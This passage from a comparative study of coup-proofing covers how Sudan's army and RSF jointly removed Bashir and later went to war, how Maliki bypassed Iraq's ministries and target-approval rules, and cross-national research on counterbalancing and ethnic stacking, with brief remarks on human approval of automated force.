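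On the evening of 10 April, Gosh visited Bashir and assured him that the protest camp would cause no trouble, according to four sources cited in Reuters' *Abandoned by the UAE, Sudan's Al Bashir was destined to fall*. Bashir went to bed. Abdelkhalig says the high command met at midnight and took an hour to agree to overthrow him. At five in the morning they replaced the guards around his house and jammed his telephones, and two officers went in to tell him. He was confused, then furious, and blamed Gosh. Reuters' sources say Gosh had telephoned intelligence officials in the Emirates in the days before to warn them of what was coming.

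Bashir had rival security services, but he put their chiefs on the same committee. Once they all agreed to remove him, none of them had a reason to warn him.

The defence minister, Ahmed Awad Ibn Ouf, announced the arrest that afternoon. International Crisis Group's *Charting a Way Forward in Sudan's Unfinished Transition* says he had reportedly delayed for hours because younger officers wanted to hand power to civilians. He was leader for a day before Burhan replaced him, with Hemedti as deputy. Many Sudanese believed Hemedti had forced the change.

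On 3 June the security forces cleared the sit-in. Opposition medics counted more than 100 dead, while the authorities told Reuters 62. Video and witness accounts indicated that the RSF committed most of the violence, but Western diplomats believed that the ruling military council as a whole had endorsed clearing the camp, if not the brutality. Several council members had declined to clear it for Bashir eight weeks earlier.

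Most of these men therefore probably did not refuse on principle. In April they would have been killing for a president who seemed likely to fall, against the wishes of many of their own soldiers. In June they were protecting their own power and had the RSF to do most of the killing. People a ruler picks to approve automated force might likewise refuse him once he seems likely to fall, but consent when their own position is at stake. They would also lack one pressure that Abdelkhalig felt, since machines do not leave their posts to defend a crowd. Both points are inferences from a single case.

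### From partners to enemies

Burhan and Hemedti needed each other at first. A law passed in 2019 had put the RSF under the army's joint chief of staff. The generals revoked that law and made the RSF answerable only to the presidency, which was vacant. In July they limited the intelligence service to gathering information, and the RSF reportedly took in many of the service's former officers. This removed a third force that might have decided a contest between the army and the RSF.

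In August the generals agreed to share power with the civilian opposition until elections. During the talks, some army commanders proposed absorbing the RSF into the army, but its leaders rejected the idea outright. In October, International Crisis Group wrote that the two forces should eventually come under one command, but warned that forcing a merger could lead to fighting.

On 25 October 2021 the two men overthrew the civilian part of the government. *Sudan's Armed Militias and the Crisis of Civil Democratic Transition* (2023) describes how former rebel militias, which a peace agreement had brought into the state, joined the army in the coup. Burhan said on television that the army had acted to prevent a civil war, according to *Surviving revolution and democratisation*. Hundreds of thousands of people protested, and Western donors froze their support.

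Hemedti soon called the coup a mistake and moved closer to the civilian politicians, some of whom hoped to gain an armed force through him. In December 2022, civilian politicians and the generals signed a framework agreement for a return to civilian rule. In later talks, the army demanded that the RSF join its ranks quickly. Craze and Makawi write that this would have ended the RSF, and that Hemedti knew it. Both sides looked for allies among militias, parties and foreign governments. Small Arms Survey's *A History of Outsourced Violence* (2025) dates the outbreak of fighting in Khartoum to 15 April 2023. Who fired first is still in dispute.

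### How a guard bargains, and why it may fight

The commander of a guard decides whether it will fight the army for the ruler, so he can bargain with the army by promising to stand aside. In April 2019 the generals could not have arrested Bashir safely while thousands of RSF men might have fought for him. They needed Hemedti's agreement, and he became, at least formally, the second most powerful man in the state, though many people considered him the most powerful. The leaders of the Popular Defence Forces had nothing comparable to offer in 1999, because the army did not fear their men. Strengthening the guard protected Bashir better from the army, but it also let the guard's commander demand more for abandoning him.

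Once Bashir was gone, the same strength made the partnership dangerous. Hemedti would have lost his protection against the generals who despised him if he had put his men under army command, while the army would have had to live with a rival that had its own foreign backers if it had left the RSF alone. Both could tolerate the arrangement under Bashir because he settled disputes and each could hope for his favour. After he fell, nobody had authority over both, and neither could trust the other's promises. By the middle of 2019 Khartoum had only two major forces, whereas Rifaat al-Assad would have needed a deal with at least three other commanders in 1984.

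Craze and Makawi think it was perhaps inevitable that Bashir's security forces would turn on each other without him, but that may be too strong. The army and the RSF ruled together for four years, and better merger terms or less foreign support might have kept the peace longer. Bashir's counterbalancing explains why Sudan had two armies in 2023, but only partly why they fought. One country also cannot show whether counterweights usually raise the risk of civil war. An approver of automated force who had no weapons could perhaps sell his refusal to a ruler's enemies, as Hemedti did, but he could not fight them if the bargain broke down.

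### The war by late 2026

The RSF held much of the capital until 2025. In October 2024, Abu Aqla Kaikel became its first major commander to change sides, which helped the army retake Khartoum the following year. Hemedti then set up a rival government in Darfur. *From militia to parallel authority* (Mohamed, 2026) describes him taking the oath in Nyala on 30 August 2025 as head of a 15-member presidential council.

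Neither side was close to winning in 2026. *Al Burhan army's goal to defeat RSF this year too ambitious* (Hendawi, 2026) found the RSF still deeply entrenched in August, although the army had recently captured a key city and a major road. *Sudan war grinds on with RSF seeking to stretch SAF's resources thin* (Hendawi, 2026) reported that by late November the army was advancing slowly in the west while the RSF made small gains in the south-east. Egypt and Saudi Arabia back the army. UN experts say the Emirates support the RSF, which the Emirates deny. The war has killed nearly 60,000 people, perhaps many more, and driven some 13 million from their homes.

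Hemedti now has trouble keeping his own commanders loyal. ABC News' *Tide shifts in Sudan's war as commanders defect from a notorious militia* (2026) reports that senior RSF officers have been changing sides almost every week, often with hundreds of fighters, to take advantage of an amnesty from Burhan. Craze and Makawi had found that the RSF cut its once generous pay after 2023 and let new units loot instead, which weakened its control over them. One commander who left in October, Siddiq Ander, accused Hemedti of concentrating power in the hands of his relatives. In November the RSF also lost the director of its counterintelligence department, which would normally be responsible for catching defectors. He belonged to Hemedti's own tribe.

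## Iraq under Nouri al-Maliki: a command office that bypassed the ministries

Omar al-Bashir fell because he needed the agreement of men who had decided to remove him. Nouri al-Maliki, prime minister of Iraq from 2006 to 2014, reduced the number of people whose agreement he needed. He led an elected government, and American advisers worked throughout his security forces until the end of 2011. Written rules required ministers and judges to consent before his elite troops could go after certain targets, which makes his case the closest of the five to a system of approval seats. He left most of these rules in place but bypassed them.

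Maliki had spent about twenty years as a leader of an exiled Shiite party that wanted to overthrow Saddam Hussein. US Embassy Baghdad's secret cable *Maliki Reshapes the National Security System* (2007) reported that this had taught him to look for treachery, and that he most feared a military coup and a Baathist revival. The occupation authorities had dissolved Saddam's army in 2003, but many officers of the new army had served in the old one.

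### An advisory staff that gave orders

Within weeks of taking office, Maliki set up a military staff called the Office of the Commander in Chief, as his predecessor had done. Officially it advised him and coordinated the security agencies. Its first head was Lieutenant General Abud Qanbar, a distant cousin of Maliki's. By May 2007 the head was Faruq al-Araji, who had retired in the 1990s as a lieutenant colonel and was now a lieutenant general. He told the Americans that his staff consisted of twenty Shiites and four Sunnis.

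According to the cable, the office in fact directed troop movements, passed on the names of people to capture or kill, dismissed commanders and ordered the release of detainees. The defence minister, a Sunni, and the head of the joint military headquarters, a Kurd, complained that al-Araji's staff was giving orders to the Baghdad Operations Command, which ran all the forces in the capital. American advisers inside that command confirmed this and added that the staff sometimes bypassed it, giving officers in the field orders that supposedly came from the prime minister.

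An officer who received such an order could not easily check whether Maliki had given it. Basima al-Jaidri, a civilian on the staff who supported the Shiite cleric Muqtada al-Sadr, told the interior minister to free three suspected members of Sadr's militia. She also replaced a list of recruits for a police brigade in Samarra, raising the share of Shiites from 60 to 87 per cent. The American commander, General David Petraeus, objected, and the embassy understood that Maliki then intervened to restore the original balance. If so, his staff had used his authority to make a change he was not prepared to defend.

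The embassy's main Iraqi informants were the men the office was bypassing, so they had reason to exaggerate. But the American advisers had seen the orders arrive, and International Crisis Group's *Loose Ends* (2010) describes the same practice three years later.

By then the office could reach commanders in most of the country. In January 2007 Maliki had insisted that the Baghdad Operations Command report to him and stay outside both ministries' chains of command, and he had put Qanbar in charge of it. The Pentagon's *9010 Report to Congress* (2009) lists similar commands in Anbar, Basra, Diyala, Karbala, Nineveh and Samarra. Each put the soldiers and police in its area under one headquarters, which was a sensible way to fight insurgents but also gave Maliki a single officer to call in each place. International Crisis Group found that he or his office often called these officers without going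 through the ministers.

A minister might therefore have no chance to object. In April 2007 Maliki told an official in the interior ministry to form a new brigade for the south. The official diverted at least 900 policemen who were due to join the fighting in Baghdad. The interior minister told Petraeus that he had known nothing about the instruction or the diversion.

By 2010 the office had operational command of two presidential brigades, fifteen independent battalions and the 56th Brigade, although all of them belonged administratively to the army. The 56th, also called the Baghdad Brigade, had about 3,000 men and guarded the Green Zone, the fortified government district. In late 2009 it detained more than 400 suspected insurgents in the northern province of Nineveh and took them to a secret prison in Baghdad, where interrogators tortured many of them. Maliki said he had not known the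 prison existed.

Maliki's allies said the office only connected him with the armed forces. Mowaffak al-Rubaie, his national security adviser until 2009, thought it had been necessary during the worst of the violence, when Iraq had no real central command. He wanted a law to settle whether the office was a channel for orders or a command in its own right, but parliament never passed one.

### Taking the best troops out of the defence ministry

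American special forces began training an Iraqi counterterrorism force in late 2003, with recruits from all the main communities. *The Iraqi Counter Terrorism Service* (Witty 2015) gives the fullest account of what became of it. In October 2006 Maliki approved an American plan that put the troops under the defence ministry's joint headquarters, with a separate civilian body to advise the prime minister and supervise from outside. Between December 2006 and April 2007 he issued three executive orders that instead placed the troops, their military command and the civilian body under him. The orders also put the civilian body, the Counter Terrorism Service, at the top of the chain of command. The Service ranked roughly as a ministry, but neither the defence minister nor the interior minister had authority over it.

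Witty thinks it is unclear who wanted the change. Some of the people he cites believed the Americans had pressed for it because defence ministry officers were warning suspects before raids. But the embassy's cable, written at the time, records that Maliki put considerable pressure on the American commander, General George Casey, to give him the force, while American planners wanted the ministry to have it. The defence minister called the arrangement unconstitutional and compared it to Saddam's control of his elite troops. Some Iraqis later made the same comparison by calling the force the "Fedayeen al-Maliki".

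The government first sent parliament a bill to legalise the service in September 2008, but it never passed. Members feared that Maliki was building a private army, and he accused the bill's opponents of links to terrorism. The service relied on his discretionary funds, partial budgets and salaries from a defence ministry that resented losing its best unit. It still grew to about 13,000 people by late 2013.

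### Who had to approve a target

The American advisers and the service built an approval procedure that was elaborate for a country at war. Intelligence agencies proposed names, which went for review to a working group, then a review group, then a validation council. Iraqi officers and American advisers sat on all three. They sent minor suspects, such as lookouts and ordinary criminals, to other agencies, then sorted the remaining targets by importance and by risk, meaning the religious or political consequences of detaining or killing the person.

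The service's director could approve a low-risk target himself. Any other target went to the Ministerial Council for National Security, whose members, according to Witty, were the prime minister, the ministers of justice, interior and defence, and the chief of staff of the joint headquarters. In urgent cases, the prime minister could approve the target alone. From 2008 the government also required a warrant for every target from a Central Criminal Court judge, who was independent of the service.

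The exception for urgent cases was the obvious weakness. If time was short, Maliki could decide alone even the politically dangerous cases that most needed several people's consent. Witty does not say who determined that a case was urgent, how often Maliki used the exception, or whether the council had to be unanimous, and he gives no example of a minister blocking a target. Maliki's critics also accused the Office of the Commander in Chief of bypassing the procedure altogether.

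Judges sometimes refused warrants, and Witty reports that warrants often came late or not at all, without explanation. But according to the defence website War on the Rocks, the service used "in-house judges" to produce warrants quickly, which is hard to reconcile with Witty's description of an independent court. Saleh al-Mutlaq, a Sunni politician and one of Maliki's harshest critics, claimed that the force seized people first and then ordered a judge to write the warrant. An officer of the force told International Crisis Group that it arrested nobody without a warrant.

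Many of the refusals protected people close to the government. Some American advisers described units that were reluctant to act against suspects with religious or sectarian ties to senior officials. Iraqi law also let a minister block an arrest warrant for someone who had been carrying out official duties. In 2007 the interior minister cited this provision in the case of Mehdi al-Gharawi, a police general accused of killings and serious abuses at a detention site. Maliki had already rejected an American request to have him arrested. A power to refuse usually limits the use of force, but in this case it kept an investigator from reaching a man accused of misusing it.

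There is less evidence of anyone refusing Maliki. In June 2009 he told the defence ministry to send 1,400 soldiers as candidates for the service. The ministry asked each of its 14 divisions for 100 men, lowered the figure to 50 and then withdrew the order. The ministry had effectively obstructed him, but over recruits, not an operation. When Maliki's office later assigned the service to guard convoys and search prisoners, the service's leaders thought this misused their men but said they had little choice.

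The Americans were probably the strongest check. They sat on every review body, went on the raids and supplied the helicopters and much of the intelligence, and Maliki could not appoint or dismiss them. Of 195 suspects the service caught while working with American advisers between February and October 2008, 52 per cent were Shiites and 48 per cent Sunnis. Sunnis were a much smaller share of the population, but Sunni extremists were a large part of the threat, so the figures do not suggest a purely sectarian force. International Crisis Group thought the American presence might have led Maliki to build up the Baghdad Brigade, which had no American advisers.

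After American forces withdrew in December 2011, the service had one American adviser for six months, down from more than a hundred at its headquarters, command and training school. Witty found that the service often followed the warrant rule carefully, partly because its leaders knew that parliament was looking for abuses. But it suspended both warrants and target reviews when the government feared major attacks, which was when the government wanted to use force on the largest scale. Before the Shiite festival of Ashura in November 2013, the service joined other forces in rounding up thousands of Sunni men in Baghdad.

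If a ruler's armed machines needed human approval to act, he could bypass the approvers as Maliki bypassed the ministries, without replacing any of them with loyalists. He would need only a rule waiving approval in emergencies and the power to declare an emergency. This is an inference from a force of soldiers, who still had to be willing to carry out the sweeps.

### Acting commanders and acting ministers

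Iraqi law required parliament to approve senior commanders, but Maliki avoided the vote by appointing them in an acting capacity. He made about 140 senior security and intelligence appointments this way, according to a 2010 newspaper report that *Loose Ends* cites. The appointments were supposed to be temporary, but many of the men stayed. Acting commanders owed their posts to Maliki alone and, unlike confirmed officers, could not point to a parliamentary vote if he tried to remove them.

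Maliki had a reasonable defence. Parliament was too divided to agree on nominees, and Abd-al-Hadi al-Hassani, a member of his coalition, argued that leaving the posts empty would help terrorists. International Crisis Group accepted that the argument had some merit at first, but reported that by 2010 even some Iraqis who had gone along with his extra powers thought they were no longer justified.

Maliki used the same method to control ministries. After the election of March 2010, he secured a second term only by agreeing to share power. The Carnegie Endowment describes a deal under which his main rival, the Iraqiya bloc, would name the defence minister and his own coalition would get the interior ministry. The defence post was vacant when the new cabinet took office that December, and Maliki filled it himself as acting minister, according to the Wikipedia article *Ministry of Defence (Iraq)*.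 He also kept the interior ministry. If the council that approved sensitive targets still had the membership set out in 2008, he held three of its five seats for a time.

Changes lower down were harder to see. In August 2011 American advisers learned that one of the service's brigades had a new commander and all new battalion commanders, but nobody told them why. By the end of 2013 many battalion commanders had never trained or served with the force. Its entrants had changed too. Shiites made up 85 per cent of the graduates of eight recent selection courses, compared with about 70 per cent of the population. Major General Fadhel Barwari, a Kurd who commanded the service's main brigade, denied that politics or sect played any part.

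### Two disputed operations in Diyala

The most serious accusations concerned Diyala, a mixed province north-east of Baghdad. In August 2008 security forces raided the governor's office, killed his secretary and arrested the chairman of the provincial security committee. Witty attributes the raid to the Counter Terrorism Service and reports that Maliki denied authorising it. International Crisis Group says that the governor wrongly blamed the service and that the raiders were from an emergency unit under the interior ministry.

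The American reaction favours Witty's version. Commanders considered ending all support for the counterterrorism force because of the raid, and advisers reviewed its targeting procedure to check that sensitive targets had the right approval. They would have had little reason to do either if they thought another ministry's unit was responsible. Even so, the record does not establish who gave the order. Several forces carried out night raids in similar uniforms, and an interior ministry commander complained that he sometimes could not tell who had made an arrest. Such confusion leaves approval rules of little use to victims, who need to know which force was supposed to follow them.

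The second case concerns Najm al-Harbi, the mayor of a town in Diyala, who stood for Iraqiya in the parliamentary election of March 2010. Security forces arrested him the month before the vote, reportedly over a homicide, soon after he criticised them in a recorded debate. A judge ordered his release for lack of evidence. A counterterrorism unit then arrived from Baghdad and took him to the capital, saying terrorism charges were pending. He won 28,000 votes, the second-highest total on his list, and was still in jail in October.

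An officer of the force said it had acted on a judge's warrant. He said al-Harbi had sheltered foreign al-Qaeda fighters in his house and helped to plan attacks, and that his party had nothing to do with it. The critics pointed to the timing and said security forces had also come looking for three other Iraqiya candidates in the province. All three hid until they had won seats and gained immunity. One of them, the lawyer Raad Dahlaki, said the authorities kept files on politicians so they could threaten them with arrest when they needed something.

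The charges against al-Harbi may have been true, and International Crisis Group could not verify the details of the case. But the officer's account and the critics' do not conflict on the main point, which is that one judge had found too little evidence to hold him and the force had a judge's warrant anyway. Requiring a judge's consent restrains a government much less if it can go to another judge after the first has refused.

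### Mosul

In June 2014 the jihadist group soon to be known as Islamic State captured Mosul, Iraq's second-largest city. It had perhaps 10,000 fighters, while the Iraqi army and police had more than 800,000 men on paper. Officers fled, and their men saw little reason to stay. The army lost 60 of its 243 combat battalions, and five of its 14 divisions disappeared or could no longer fight.

Witty puts much of the blame on the way Maliki chose commanders. After the Americans left, political reliability counted for more than skill, and popular or energetic officers lost their posts because they looked like a threat. Many of their replacements stole the money for their soldiers' food, sold fuel on the black market and let men stay at home in return for part of their pay. Al-Gharawi, whose arrest Maliki had refused to order in 2007, commanded the forces in Nineveh when its capital, Mosul, fell.

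The centralised command had worried the Americans for years. The Pentagon judged in *Measuring Stability and Security in Iraq* (2009) that it hampered both planning and coordinated operations at every level. Maliki also changed his commanders often. In May 2013, a year before the collapse, he ordered new heads for divisions and operations commands across the country, according to Firstpost's *Iraq PM orders army reshuffle in wake of bloody attacks* (2013).

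Appointing loyalists cannot be the whole explanation, because Maliki had put them into the Counter Terrorism Service too, and it held together. It had suffered heavy losses in Anbar that spring and went on to defend the Baiji oil refinery after other units had fled. Its men had better training and about twice the pay of ordinary soldiers, and Witty thinks its position outside the defence ministry protected it from the worst corruption. He is a retired American officer who relied heavily on former advisers, so he may give American training too much credit. Still, the contrast suggests that loyal commanders did most damage where nobody stopped them from robbing their own units. Maliki's treatment of Sunnis had also made Mosul, a largely Sunni city, much harder to defend.

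He first responded by removing more commanders. *Iraqi PM retires two top security officers* (2014) reports that he retired the heads of the ground forces and the federal police on 5 July. In August the president asked Haider al-Abadi, a member of Maliki's own party, to form a government. Fox News (2015) reports that Maliki sent elite army units into the streets of Baghdad just before the announcement. The next day Maliki called the nomination unconstitutional but told the security forces to stay out of the dispute, and on 14 August he gave up his claim to the premiership.

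Many people had expected the Counter Terrorism Service to keep Maliki in office. It did nothing, but there is no record that he asked it to act, so this was not necessarily a refusal.

### What Abadi did with the office

Abadi became prime minister in September 2014 and abolished al-Araji's post that month. He also retired two senior commanders who had been in Mosul when it fell (Rudaw, *Iraq’s New Premier Shakes Up Military*). In November, after a corruption investigation, he relieved 26 officers of their commands, retired 10 and appointed 18 (*Iraqi PM shakes up military in push against graft*, 2014). The government said the interior ministry would resume managing security (Iraqi Embassy, *Prime Minister Al-Abadi Visits Baghdad Operations Command*, 2014). Ali (2014), an analyst of Iraq's security forces, pointed out that the changes did not appear to touch the interior ministry, which the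 Iranian-backed Badr Organization controlled.

Abadi removed the office but kept most of the powers it had exercised for Maliki. The constitution still made the prime minister commander in chief, the Washington Institute notes. The Counter Terrorism Service still answered directly to him in 2018, when the institute published Witty's second study. That August, during a dispute over withdrawing militias from towns, Abadi ordered that no formation move without the commander in chief's approval, Rudaw reported. Saddam had imposed a similar rule on his army because he feared a coup, but Abadi was trying to control armed groups that often ignored him.

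The service's leaders remained easy to replace. Between October and December 2023, the government removed almost all the senior officers who had led it against Islamic State, including its commander and all three brigade commanders, according to the Washington Institute. Ajel News' *Iraqi prime minister orders sweeping changes in military leadership* (2026) reports that another prime minister, Ali al-Zaidi, made sweeping changes at the top of the armed forces in July 2026. Channel 8's *Iraqi PM Orders Major Restructuring of National Security Apparatus* describes a directive to merge three command bodies into a new office in the Green Zone. The office would directly oversee the defence and interior ministries, the Counter Terrorism Service and the National Intelligence Service, giving it broader formal authority than Maliki's office ever had.

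## What comparisons across many countries show

The rulers in the five cases trusted different people and set different forces against their armies.

| Case | Basis of loyalty | Counterweight to the army | How it failed or lasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq, Saddam Hussein | Clan and home town, then favoured tribes; shared guilt | Republican Guard, with a Special Republican Guard to watch it | Survived plots by officers, tribes and relatives; fell to a foreign invasion in 2003 |
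| Syria, the Assads | Family and Alawite sect | Several guard forces around Damascus under rival commanders | Survived a brother's challenge in 1984 and mass desertion after 2011; the army dissolved in 2024 |
| Saudi Arabia | Royal family and allied tribes | National Guard under its own prince | No successful army coup; the king and his son took over the rival forces in 2017 |
| Sudan, Omar al-Bashir | Party and riverain Arab officers; militias recruited by tribe | Popular Defence Forces, later the Rapid Support Forces | Guard and army removed him together in 2019 and went to war with each other in 2023 |
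| Iraq, Nouri al-Maliki | Officers who owed their posts to him alone | Counter Terrorism Service and Baghdad Brigade | No coup; he lost office in 2014 after much of the army collapsed |

The regular army did not overthrow the ruler by itself in any of these countries. Sudan's generals came closest, but they needed the guard commander's agreement. The most dangerous challengers tended to be men the ruler had put in command, such as Rifaat al-Assad and Hemedti. Three of the armies collapsed when an enemy advanced on them.

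Five cases cannot establish a rule, partly because of how scholars chose them. Quinlivan wrote about Saudi Arabia, Iraq and Syria when all three regimes had survived every recent plot. De Bruin (2021), in *6+1 Questions*, an interview about her book, objected that many earlier studies looked at rulers who counterbalanced their armies and stayed in power. To tell whether counterbalancing kept them there, one also has to look at rulers who counterbalanced and fell, and at rulers who never tried it.

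### Guards make coups fail but may not stop officers from trying

De Bruin used more than 2,200 government documents, memoirs, news stories and other sources to catalog the security forces of 110 countries over fifty years. She recorded who supervised each force, who served in it, what equipment it had and where it operated, to identify the forces that could obstruct a coup. Gutmann, reviewing her book, called it the most comprehensive account to date of whether counterbalancing works.

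In *Preventing Coups d'état*, De Bruin (2018) reported that coup attempts are less likely to succeed against rulers who counterbalance their armies, but that these rulers do not face fewer attempts. She also reported that the odds of an attempt rise in the year after a ruler creates a new security force.

Rival forces might defeat a coup in two ways. They might make it hard to organise, because officers of separate forces seldom meet and plotters may have to announce the coup before they know who will join it. Or the members of a guard might resist because they expect the new rulers to disband them or reduce their status. De Bruin compared these explanations in sixteen coup attempts, of which twelve failed and four succeeded. According to The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing How to Prevent Coups d’État*, she found that the guards' fear for their future, and the resistance it led to, mattered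 much more than coordination problems. She also checked whether military strength could explain her results, and found that it was only weakly correlated with counterbalancing and with the success of coups.

If guards resist coups because of what they expect to lose, plotters can try to change that expectation, as Sudan's generals did with Hemedti. De Bruin's explanation would also fit the war that followed, since the army threatened the RSF with such a loss by demanding to absorb it.

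The risk from creating a new force seems to depend on its type. When De Bruin divided her data by type, new popular militias and intelligence services raised the risk of a coup attempt in the following year, while new presidential guards and militarised police had no statistically significant effect. She also compared four rulers who created counterweights in the 1960s and 1970s. Siaka Stevens in Sierra Leone and Fidel Castro in Cuba set up paramilitary police and stayed in power. Modibo Keita in Mali relied on a popular militia and Kwame Nkrumah in Ghana on a presidential guard, and soldiers overthrew both. Ghana does not fit well with the statistical result for presidential guards, but the lack of a significant effect does not prove that new guards are harmless. There may have been too few of them to detect an effect.

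Sudan is an uncertain example of the danger. Bashir faced an alleged plot within months of founding the Popular Defence Forces, but he had also seized power less than a year before, and new rulers are in danger anyway. In *The Myth of Coup-proofing*, Holger Albrecht found that plotters in the Middle East and North Africa tend to strike either immediately after a change of ruler or after a ruler has held office so long that he looks like a lame duck. Bashir's fall after thirty years fits the second pattern, and Rifaat's challenge came when illness made his brother's rule seem near its end. Albrecht also found that coups succeed more often when the central military leadership supports them, as it did in Khartoum in 2019.

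A new force may therefore provoke officers to attempt a coup, or rulers may create one because they already face a higher risk of a coup. De Bruin argues that counterbalancing causes the extra attempts, but concedes that she cannot show this with her data. An earlier study by Belkin and Schofer did find more of these forces in regimes at higher risk.

Research on what rulers do after a coup fails gives this doubt some support. Timoneda used data on dictatorships in 114 countries between 1946 and 2010 to argue that a failed coup gives a ruler an opening to take power from his allies quickly. Failed assassinations and the outbreak of civil wars, which come from outside the regime, did not have this effect. *Civil-Military Relations in the Aftermath of Coups* (2025) examines how dictators manage to divide their forces when the army might retaliate, and builds on the idea that timing decides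 whether they succeed. If rulers mostly create guards in such openings, comparing the number of coups before and after a guard is created will mix the guard's effect with that of the crisis that led to it.

This doubt is less damaging to the finding on success. If mainly threatened rulers counterbalance, we would expect coups against them to succeed more often than coups against secure rulers. De Bruin found the opposite, so the guards probably do help defeat coups.

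Researchers still disagree about whether parallel guard units also deter coup attempts. Jonathan Powell, in *Determinants of the Attempting and Outcome of Coups d'état*, studied countries around the world from 1961 to 2000 and found that counterbalancing reduced both attempts and their chance of success. He expected rival forces to deter plotters by making it harder for soldiers to coordinate, the explanation for which De Bruin found less support. The two may disagree partly because they measured different things. De Bruin checked whether each force could act as a counterweight and separated the creation of a force from its continued existence. A guard that angers officers in its first year could still discourage them from attempting a coup once they are used to it. Both studies support the claim that guards make coups more likely to fail.

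How well a measure prevents coups also depends on the plotters' rank. Albrecht and Eibl (2018) collected data on the perpetrators of coups in the Middle East and North Africa, on public spending and on officers' salaries. Counterbalancing and a larger share of spending on defence worked better against coups by elite officers. Higher social spending reduced the risk of coups by lower-ranking combat officers. Political liberalisation made combat officers less likely to attempt a coup but elite officers more likely to, possibly because junior officers live more like the rest of the population and share its grievances, while senior officers have privileges that a more open government might remove.

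Rulers may have good reason to fear junior officers more. Albrecht and Koehler conclude that coups by leading officers usually rearrange the elite but leave the authoritarian system in place, while successful coups from lower in the ranks can bring down the whole regime and sometimes open the way to democracy. A ruler who relies on a guard may therefore be best protected against the kind of coup that would harm his associates least, which would help explain why they sometimes join such coups.

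### Stacked armies and the leaders who inherit them

Ethnic stacking ties an army to the ruler's group, which becomes dangerous if someone from another group takes office. Harkness (2018) studied this in *Statistical Tests*, a chapter of her book on African armies, using data from archives in Africa, Europe and the United States. When power passed to a leader from outside an ethnically stacked army's group, the risk of a coup rose from under 25 per cent to 66 per cent. Officers in such an army have reason to expect the new leader to replace them with his own people, much as the guards De Bruin describes expect a new regime to disband them.

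None of the five cases tests this directly. Hafez al-Assad left Syria to his son, and the outsiders who took over in Iraq in 2003 and in Syria in 2024 dissolved the old army instead of trying to command it. But Harkness's result suggests that stacking creates a problem that will not appear during a ruler's own time in office, because it may fall on his successor instead.

Harkness's later and much larger record, *The Ethnic Stacking in Africa Dataset* (2022), covers all African countries from independence to 2018, with information on 95.7 per cent of their leaders. *Ethnic stacking keeps dictators in power* (University of St Andrews, 2021) summarises the results. Only 32.1 per cent of the leaders stacked their security forces, and almost none did so in the more consolidated electoral democracies. Leaders who did not stack stayed in power for an average of 71.5 months, or about six years.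 Those who stacked only the regular military averaged 111.2 months, and those who created and personally controlled paramilitary units from their own ethnic group averaged 147.7. Leaders who recruited from a subdivision of their ethnic group, as Saddam did with his clan, lasted longest, with an average of 186.1 months.

These averages do not show how many months a ruler gains by stacking. The leaders who did not stack include elected presidents who left office because they lost an election or finished their terms. A ruler also needs time to build a paramilitary unit. If officers overthrow him after six months, the data may record him as never having had one, although he might have built one had he survived. Long tenure may therefore be a cause of these units as well as a result.

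Comparing leaders by how far down the ranks they stacked the military is more revealing. Leaders who placed members of their own group only in the highest ranks ruled for an average of 132.1 months. The average was 111.1 months for those who stacked the whole officer corps and 97 for those who also stacked the ordinary soldiers. Perhaps stacking the lower ranks offends more people and protects the ruler less. But rulers in greater danger may also have stacked further down the ranks, and they would have ruled for less time anyway.

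These figures leave out who holds the civilian posts. Lindemann (2011), in *The Ethnic Politics of Coup Avoidance*, argued that an army's ethnic composition matters mainly in relation to the government's. He called an institution biased if one ethnic group monopolised its key posts, polarised if two contending groups divided them, and balanced if no group had a clear advantage. He expected the risk of a coup to be low if government and army were both balanced, or if both favoured the same group. He expected a high risk if they favoured different groups, because the group that held the army could use it to take the government. The risk would also be high if the same two groups divided both institutions, because each group's politicians would look for allies among its officers, and either side might strike first out of fear. He expected a medium risk if only one institution was balanced.

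Lindemann illustrated this with Zambia and Uganda. During fieldwork in 2008 and 2009, he compiled lists of ministers, deputy ministers and army officers, and identified each person's ethnicity with the help of many Zambians and Ugandans. He could find lists of army officers only for selected years. Zambia had a balanced government and a balanced army, and all three coup attempts there between 1980 and 1997 failed. In Uganda, four coups succeeded between 1966 and 1985. Lindemann linked them to mismatches between government and army, or to the same polarisation in both. No coup succeeded under Idi Amin or Yoweri Museveni, when the same groups dominated both institutions.

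Zambia differs from the five cases because its presidents avoided successful coups without giving their own ethnic group control of the army. Lindemann reasoned that officers in a balanced army have fewer grievances and that members of different groups watch one another. The rulers in the table paid separate intelligence agencies to watch their officers, but a mixed officer corps may provide some of this surveillance itself.

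Uganda supports Lindemann's theory less clearly. Amin faced eight failed coup attempts between July 1971 and June 1977, so favouring one group did not keep soldiers from trying. De Bruin's finding about counterbalancing is similar, although Amin used a different method. Lindemann also acknowledged that Amin's government was a military regime, which makes a match between its soldiers and its politicians less surprising. He called the comparison a check on whether the theory was plausible and said that a proper test would need data on many African armies, which did not yet exist. Harkness's dataset now provides some of that data.

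### Who obeys during an uprising

A guard unit that can defeat a coup may still refuse to fire on a crowd. Theodore McLauchlin's *Loyalty Strategies and Military Defection in Rebellion* (2010) compares rebellions in Syria, Jordan and Iran to find which methods hold an army together when the threat comes from outside it. It distinguishes between rewarding and punishing individuals and favouring an ethnic group.

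A soldier who serves for pay, or out of fear of punishment, has to keep judging whether the regime will be able to pay or punish him next month. If a rebellion makes him doubt it, he may leave. His departure gives the next man more reason to doubt it, so an army can collapse because its members expect it to. Under ethnic preference, by contrast, soldiers know in advance which side others will assume they are on. Members of the excluded group have a reason to leave because they know the regime distrusts them, while members of the favoured group expect the rebels to treat them as enemies. McLauchlin therefore predicted that a rebellion by the excluded group might lead that group's soldiers to defect, but that the favoured group's soldiers would stay.

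In Iraq in 1991, many Kurdish units in the north and some Shiite units in the south defected, while most Sunni units stayed loyal. In Syria after 2011, according to the Belfer Center, desertion spread among subordinates while the top officers remained with the regime. A single defection rate for a whole army may therefore average two groups that behave in opposite ways. In such an army, a ruler can depend on his own group and still be unable to use most of his soldiers.

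Members of the favoured group can also defect, as they did in Yemen. The Belfer Center contrasts the defection of whole units in Yemen with the individual desertions in Syria. Ali Mohsen al-Ahmar, who commanded an armoured division and came from President Saleh's own tribe, declared his support for the protesters in March 2011. He had enough troops and influence of his own to expect a place in whatever followed Saleh. Fear of the rebels keeps someone loyal only if he thinks they will treat him as an enemy, and a powerful commander may be able to negotiate with them.

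The collapse of the Syrian regime in 2024 also limits McLauchlin's argument, because most Alawite officers did not fight to the end for Bashar al-Assad. Ethnic preference may delay the collapse of confidence that McLauchlin described without ruling it out.

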